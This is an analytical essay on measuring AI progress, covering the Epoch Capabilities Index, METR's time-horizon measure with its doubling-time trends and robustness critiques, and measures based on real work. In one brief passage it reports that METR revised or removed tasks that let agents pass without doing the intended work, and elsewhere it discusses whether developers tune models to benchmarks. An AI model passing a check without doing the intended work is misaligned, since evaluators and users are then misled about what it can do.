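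Erben and colleagues describe pre-training compute as strongly correlated with an individual model's loss, less strongly with its average performance across many tasks, and not reliably with its performance on a single task. This supports using compute to forecast the general level of AI capability, but not to predict when a model will be able to do a particular task.

Adjusting training compute for algorithmic efficiency improves its fit with capabilities partly by definition. When a model performs better than its training compute would suggest, analysts conclude that its methods were more efficient and raise its effective compute. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Effective compute can describe that improvement accurately, but only forecasters who already expected the efficiency gain could have predicted the improvement.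 A fair test would be to estimate the gain from earlier models and check the estimate against later ones.

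## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

Researchers who estimate efficiency gains from test results need scores they can compare over several years, but AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one longer series. It is a function-based metric because it uses only test results, but its unit doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work.

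### The short life of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.25% (Manifold prediction market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of the test (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 unpublished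 problems, or 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that AI models had by then solved every problem at least once, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which makes earlier scores hard to compare with later ones. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the original Tier 4 at 40%, so even a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% therefore corresponds to about 63% of the problems without errors (0.38 ÷ 0.6).

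Epoch AI has a harder test, but it is too hard for most models. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models attempted 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. A forecaster who switched to this test when Tier 4 saturated would have seen GPT-6 Astra's score fall from 97.6% to 3% and could not have ranked the other four models.

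### Capability, difficulty and slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapts a method from educational testing called item response theory. An item response model compares students who took different exams by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Ho and his colleagues treated each AI model as a student and each benchmark as a single question:

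score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The score is between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar capability, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capabilities.

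The equation also shows how much information a benchmark loses as it saturates. The expected score p rises with capability at a rate of α × p × (1 − p). This rate is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.0475α at 95%, so a model at 95% needs about five times as large a gain in capability to add one percentage point. In an example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

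To fit the equation, a computer adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and his colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption about progress.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

The equation can be rearranged to give the gap between a model and a benchmark:

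C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. Both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A was tested only on the easy benchmark, model C only on the hard one, and model B on both.

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 82% | 38% | 1.5 |
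| C | – | 73% | 3 |

A's score of 50% puts its capability at 0. B's 82% puts its capability at 1.5, because ln(0.82 ÷ 0.18) is about 1.5. B's 38% on the hard benchmark puts it about 0.5 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 2. C's 73% on the hard benchmark puts its capability about 1 above that difficulty, at about 3.

C is therefore 3 units more capable than A, although they have no test in common. The equation also predicts that C would score about 95% on the easy benchmark and A about 12% on the hard one.

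This result depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 1.75 and C's capability at only 2.25. B's scores alone can't show which slope is right, but a second shared model's scores could. If A also took the hard benchmark, a score near 12% would support a slope of 1, and one near 3% a slope of 2. Ho and his colleagues therefore wanted plenty of overlap between benchmarks and dropped models with results on three or fewer.

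### Fixing the scale and adding benchmarks

Test scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

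The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Their scores have no margin of error because every other model is scored relative to them. They are reference points, like the VAX-11/780 with its rating of 1 MIPS, but nobody has to keep them running because their old test results are enough.

The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Before adding a benchmark, it adjusts the scores for guessing and known errors. On a test with four options per question, for example, random guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 60%. It then refits the whole statistical model, so a new benchmark can slightly change the scores of models already in the index.

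Epoch AI treats a new version of a benchmark as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope. The index includes both versions of FrontierMath Tier 4, but if a model has taken both, Epoch AI uses only the newer score. The models' scores on other benchmarks therefore link the two versions. SPEC, by contrast, leaves forecasters to link its CPU suites themselves.

The method works poorly for a benchmark that is still too hard for almost every model. If most scores are close to zero, many combinations of difficulty and slope fit them about equally well. Ho and his colleagues think this probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

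### How stable the results are

In the main version of their analysis, Ho and his colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. They also repeated the analysis with different choices.

- **Different benchmarks.** They dropped a random selection of benchmarks 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.
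- **A different reference benchmark.** Replacing WinoGrande changed the estimates only slightly.
- **A different curve.** A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did. It explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4%.
- **A longer period.** Including the few results from before 2023 reduced growth to 0.42 units a year.

They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to popular tests by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published their own results with other benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

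These checks show that no single benchmark drives the result, but they are weaker evidence about the collection as a whole. Random selections from a math-heavy collection will usually be math-heavy too. The test for tuning would also miss gains that carried over to both groups of benchmarks, for example if developers trained models on the general style of benchmark questions.

FrontierMath offers a more direct test of tuning, because OpenAI paid for it and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model would more likely have scored higher on those than on the withheld ones.

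### Independent of chips, but not of computing

The type of chip a model runs on doesn't directly affect its ECI. If a developer moved a model from graphics processors to Groq's chips and it gave the same answers, its score would stay the same, but its total in H100 equivalents could change a lot. The ECI also captures the full improvement from a better training method, without anyone having to estimate an efficiency gain.

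However, the amount of computing used during a test affects the score. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, a model can use up to 1 million tokens per problem and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. On FrontierMath Erdős, each attempt has a budget of $300. With larger budgets and more attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems instead of two, but the total cost rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000.

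A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that is not part of the ECI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The higher score cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, so a table of scores and budgets would not have explained the difference.

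Epoch AI takes the best score a model achieves under any setting, to measure the upper end of what each model can do. This is reasonable for forecasting what AI will be able to do at all, but it favours models that people have tested in many ways. It also means that cheaper hardware can raise a model's score, because if the price of computing halves, testers can let the model reason for twice as long for the same money. The ECI doesn't separate this gain from an improvement in the model itself, so a forecaster who cares about cost needs a second number, such as the price per task.

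### One number for many abilities

The equation gives each model a single capability score, as if all benchmarks measured the same thing. This works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

The exceptions follow a pattern. In Ho and his colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

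Newer models show similar differences. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares the general index with versions for single fields:

| Model | General ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. Its lead on the general index therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, and a mix with more programming and less mathematics could put Claude Fable 5.1 first.

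Epoch AI calculates domain-specific versions of the index by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. *Domain-specific ECI* warns that this method makes scores in every field rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The results can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming over several years.

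The choice of benchmarks also determines which abilities the index measures. The general index contains almost no tests of cybersecurity, so Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks to produce a version for that field. A benchmark's weight can also be partly accidental, because splitting it into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence. Standard item response models avoid this problem by using the result on each question, but for many benchmarks only the overall scores are available.

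### Does capability have a natural unit?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics accept that the index ranks models roughly correctly, but object that the size of the gaps between them comes from the equation, not the test results.

A change of variables makes the objection clear. Let K = e^C and d = e^D. The equation becomes:

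score = K^α ÷ (K^α + d^α)

Both equations predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result can show whether progress is linear or exponential. When C rises steadily by 0.55 a year, K grows by 73% a year. GPT-5 is 1.05 units more capable than GPT-4 if capability is measured by C, and 2.9 times as capable if it is measured by K.

How fast models appear to improve also depends on the assumed shape of the benchmark curves. If the part of the scale between 140 and 150 were stretched to twice its length and every benchmark's curve were bent to match, the predicted scores would stay the same, but progress through that range would look twice as fast. Epoch AI's equation rules out such stretching by assuming that all benchmarks have curves of the same basic shape. If each benchmark's curve could have a different shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

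New benchmarks could also distort the trend, because people design them to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length. If the collection shifted towards the strengths of the newest models, some of the 2024 acceleration that Ho and his colleagues found may come from the change in tests.

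One reply is that the exact curve matters little, because most plausible curves are nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. Changing the curve would mainly alter the gaps between individual models and leave the broad trend intact. But the cut-off straight line fits equally well, which also helps the critics, because it means the data can't show which curve is right.

Another reply is to compare the ECI with IQ, which also has no natural unit but summarises a real tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. AI models show a similar tendency across benchmarks, which is a good reason to believe that the index measures something general. However, this tendency supports the ranking of models more than the distances between them.

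Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are meaningless on their own and that other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The same progress was therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Epoch AI still holds that a steeper ECI trend indicates faster progress, and the objection weakens this claim most.

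Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by converting their predictions back into test scores. For example, a model with an ECI of 160 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI, and that score doesn't depend on the scale used for the index. Forecasters still have to choose a scale on which to extend the trend, since straight lines through C and K give different forecasts. Hindcasting can show which choice would have worked better in the past, as it can for the logarithm of a price. Anyone who claims that AI progress is speeding up should name the scale, and the claim is more convincing if a measure with a concrete unit, such as dollars or hours, shows the same change.

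### Measuring abilities or counting tasks

The ECI is an ability-based measure, which means it estimates a general trait from test results. A task-based measure counts how much of a defined job a system completes, such as sums per second or the share of a company's support requests that it resolves. Task-based measures have units that non-specialists can understand, but each one can compare systems only while its task is neither trivial for all of them nor impossible for all of them. An ability scale can extend beyond that range, but its units are hard to interpret without a list of benchmarks.

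A weighted average of benchmark scores is a compromise between the ECI and Nordhaus's ideal index, which would weight tasks by their economic importance. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company weights each capability by how often real tasks in the field require it. In the ECI, a benchmark most influences a model's score when it separates models of that level well, regardless of the economic value of the tasks it tests.

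Scores on a weighted average are not comparable before and after its tests change. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two tests, and a model scores 96% and 40%, for an average of 68. The publisher then replaces the nearly saturated test with a harder one, on which the model scores 30%. The model's score on the index falls to 35, although the model has not changed. The publisher must either start a new series or run the old models on the new test. In the ECI, the 30% would mostly affect the estimated difficulty of the new test, provided that enough other models had taken it.

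Artificial Analysis runs every component benchmark itself, so it can retest old models for as long as they remain available. It also has more control over the test conditions than Epoch AI, which combines its own results with scores from public leaderboards and developers. Epoch AI can include many more benchmarks this way, but some of the differences between its scores will reflect how each group ran the test.

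## METR's time horizon: task difficulty in human working time

A scale such as the ECI can rank models that never took the same test, but its scores are hard for non-specialists to interpret. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead expresses AI ability in hours of human work. An AI agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run programs and work through many steps.

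The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart of time horizons with Moore's law and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's scores. METR has struggled to find tasks long enough for the newest agents, and critics disagree with METR about how well human time measures difficulty.

### From success rates to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. In a three-second task, the agent has to say which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it has to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour task it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.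 A computer scores every attempt.

METR then timed skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve:

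probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S-shape as in the ECI, but is drawn against the logarithm of human time. The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people.

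Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Each time the task length quadruples, the odds of success fall by a factor of four, so β is 1. The agent's time horizon is two hours, where the curve crosses 50%. The curve predicts success on 98% of attempts at two-minute tasks and 6% at 32-hour tasks.

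Someone who needs more reliable work can use the 80% time horizon:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For this agent it is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real agents were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. The 50% horizon of the leading models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon is much shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to predict that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

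### Why human time, and whose

The time a person needs for a task doesn't depend on an AI model's chips, parameters or training methods, so METR could put GPT-2 and the reasoning models of 2025 on the same scale despite their very different training. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

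Nordhaus also used people as his reference, setting manual calculation equal to one. He measured how much faster a machine did the same calculations, whereas METR measures whether an agent can complete the task.

Measuring difficulty in human working time also makes tasks easier to replace. Each METR task is rated by how long it takes people, so two versions of the suite don't need anchors to link them, as versions of an ordinary benchmark do. In principle, METR could replace the whole suite and still compare new agents with old ones, as long as it timed people in the same way.

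The time horizon depends on whose working time METR measures. In a small experiment with changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If those ratios applied generally, an agent with a 12-hour horizon based on contractors' times would have a horizon of 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes based on maintainers' times. METR recommends interpreting its figures as the time a new employee or freelancer would need, because the people it timed had little background knowledge of each project.

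Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the testers were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This is a serious problem for comparing an agent with a typical programmer, but a smaller one for measuring growth, provided the same bias affects short and long tasks.

### More long tasks, and a ceiling

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

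The extra tasks made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The extra tasks also changed the trend for recent models.

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

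The 197-day figure comes from a combined series, because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. The later trends became steeper because most estimates for newer models rose, while those for GPT-4 fell. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

Both versions show faster growth since 2024, as does the ECI. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) warns that the two measures may share a flaw, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence of acceleration. METR's revision makes a shared flaw more plausible, since changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

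Version 1.1 soon became too easy. METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to locate a 50% point. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time.

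METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers almost a year of progress. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even so, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the result strengthened many observers' feeling that AI was becoming more autonomous surprisingly fast.

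### The November 2026 update

Before the Mythos result, the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks of between 16 hours and five days. Timing people on long tasks takes many hours of work. Three people each spending 167 hours on a one-month task would take 501 hours in total, about a fifth of all the human testing in the original study. Many testers might also fail, which would leave no successful time to record.

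According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some tasks in METR's new suite, TH2, would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Where METR could not time people, it had to estimate the difficulty. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used TH2 to study abilities that could speed up AI research.

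The reported doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the original seven months. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so one can't attribute the whole difference to faster progress.

The update uses a capability index called MCI alongside the time horizon. In principle, a capability index doesn't need human completion times, which is useful when nobody can time a person on the task.

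Estimated lengths are a weakness of any suite of very long tasks. In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined METR's earlier methods and found that about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length. A factor of four is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the reported rate. Errors in different directions partly cancel out across many tasks, but a tendency to overestimate the length of long tasks would not.

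### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

In an analysis for METR, Barry tested other choices that METR could reasonably have made. The table shows how these choices affect the results for recent models, which are the most sensitive because they are close to the limit of what the task suite can measure.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
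| Using other plausible success curves | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public (Claude Opus 4.6) | Down by 40% | Down for most recent models |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10–15% | Smaller change |
| Correcting for errors in task length | Down by about 30%, but possibly 0–60% | Up by about 20%, but possibly 0–50% |

The choice of curve matters because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the formula predicts one failure in about 2,900 attempts at a 15-second task if the slope is 1, and one in about eight million if the slope is 2. A few careless failures therefore rule out a steep curve, even if one would fit the long tasks better.

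Barry demonstrated this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Errors in task length, by contrast, give agents too much credit for solving the tasks that appear longest, because METR probably overestimated the length of many of them. Barry tried to correct for this by adding further random errors to the data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to data with no errors. The correction is very uncertain because it extends a trend into a range without data.

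Most of these changes leave the horizon inside METR's published interval. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, one that could often change the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Almost all of the effect of leaving out public tasks came from five machine-learning problems, which shows how much a few tasks can matter. Opus 4.6 did very well on those five, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

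*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times that METR used to calculate task length. In the original study, people failed 272 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR ignored the failures. Suppose one person completes a task in two hours and another gives up after four. METR would record two hours, although a typical person would probably need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

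The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too. This moves the line on the logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Forecasters can therefore trust the growth rate more than the level, as with Nordhaus's index. But they need both to predict when agents will reach a one-month horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3-fold error in the level moves the predicted date by about five months.

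An error that changes with task length would affect the slope too. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take and make progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Kwa and colleagues may have seen a related effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The horizon doubled every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench Verified times were estimates for engineers who already knew the software, and may have been too short, especially for the easier repairs.

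### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used this equation:

ln(odds of success) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is the same for all models. METR's method is the case where f is a straight line.

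The estimated curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A hypothetical model that succeeds on 52% of 3-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks has a 50% horizon of around 10 minutes. If a small improvement adds four percentage points to both rates, the model succeeds on 52% of 30-minute tasks, and its horizon more than triples to over 30 minutes. But someone using the model would hardly notice the difference.

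Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by hiding groups of related tasks, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the hidden results. Their curves predicted better than a straight line on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the flat stretch is not a reason to reject the horizons estimated for recent models.

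Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale without a natural unit. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. Because METR's straight line smooths over the flat stretch, its horizons behave more like ability scores than literal numbers of minutes, and in that respect they are closer to the ECI than their unit suggests.

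Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They worry that f could be flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where version 1.1 has no tasks. An agent might then move from a one-week to a one-month horizon with little improvement, or stay at one week for a long time. A method that assumes a straight line can't detect either change in slope.

### Exponential or S-shaped growth

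Critics also dispute the trend over time. Some fit a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve to the horizons, which implies that growth will slow and eventually stop. This curve is separate from the S-shaped curve METR uses to relate an agent's success to task length.

METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, and that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential. The growth rate of a sigmoid with a ceiling L is:

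growth rate = k × (1 − h ÷ L)

The constant k is the initial growth rate. When the horizon is 2 hours, the growth rate is 98% of k if the ceiling is 100 hours and 99.8% of k if the ceiling is 1,000 hours. That difference is too small to detect in data where a single horizon may be wrong by a factor of two, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

This is a good argument against using a sigmoid to predict when progress will stop, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Jonas Moss argued on LessWrong in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between different trajectories. METR did find that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But curves that fit past data similarly well can still give different forecasts, as the curves fitted to Koh and Magee's series do.

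New results have so far favoured the exponential. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours under version 1.1. Six months later Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, so a sigmoid that levelled off at five or six hours would probably already be wrong. The evidence is not conclusive, because the lower bound for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours. A suite whose tasks are too short can also produce a false plateau, because further improvement cannot be measured once agents solve nearly all of them.

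### What task length leaves out

Human time predicts difficulty well on average. In the original suite, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in tasks' success rates, averaged over all models. Human time is less reliable for predicting whether a particular agent will succeed at a particular task. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

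In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of their difficulty. One reason for doubt is that a task can take a long time because it is hard or because there is a lot to do. METR tries to exclude tasks of the second kind. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because an agent could work on each one independently of the others.

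Even a task whose parts depend on each other might be long without being especially difficult at any point. If an agent had the same small risk of failing in every minute of work, its chance of success would be:

probability of success = e^(−λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the risk per minute. If this risk were constant, the 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter, so success falls more gradually with task length than a constant risk implies. One would expect this if tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty.

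Human working time can also be a poor measure of task difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found human time a poor predictor of success across a broad range of economic tasks. Watching a video for an hour and debugging a program for an hour make very different demands on a model.

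Within software, messiness is probably the most important missing variable. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether resources were limited, whether the environment changed during the task and whether the problem was new. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both.

Forecasters could easily correct for messiness if it always shortened the horizon by the same factor. For example, if an agent's horizon were ten times shorter on messy work than on METR's tasks, and doubled every 3.6 months on both, agents would become able to do messy work about a year after clean tasks of the same length. But if progress is slower on messy work, the delay grows every year.

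METR's original tasks are a weak test of this, because even the messier ones are fairly clean. Witkin notes that a computer can score them all, none involves working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. In a later study, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers goes too far, since a program that passes its tests is often valuable. But it's a fair objection to treating an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work in any job.

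Company data also suggest a large gap between benchmark horizons and performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links such weaknesses to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Choosing a good research direction is much harder to reward, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

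This gives forecasters a reason to expect slower progress on judgment than on METR's software tasks, but one set of results can't show how fast the gap is changing. To measure that, METR would have to give the same judgment tasks to several generations of models. It would also need a different unit for some of these tasks, since the time a person takes to score an argument is a weak indicator of how well they score it.

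## Success on real work: company research tasks and paid projects

METR chooses tasks that are suitable for testing, so forecasters still have to judge how closely those tasks resemble real work. Measuring how often AI succeeds at actual jobs is more direct. OpenAI does this with the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents, and two public measures, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, use the work of experienced professionals. The results are easy to understand, but scoring the work is expensive. A company's figures can also change simply because its staff start using agents for different tasks.

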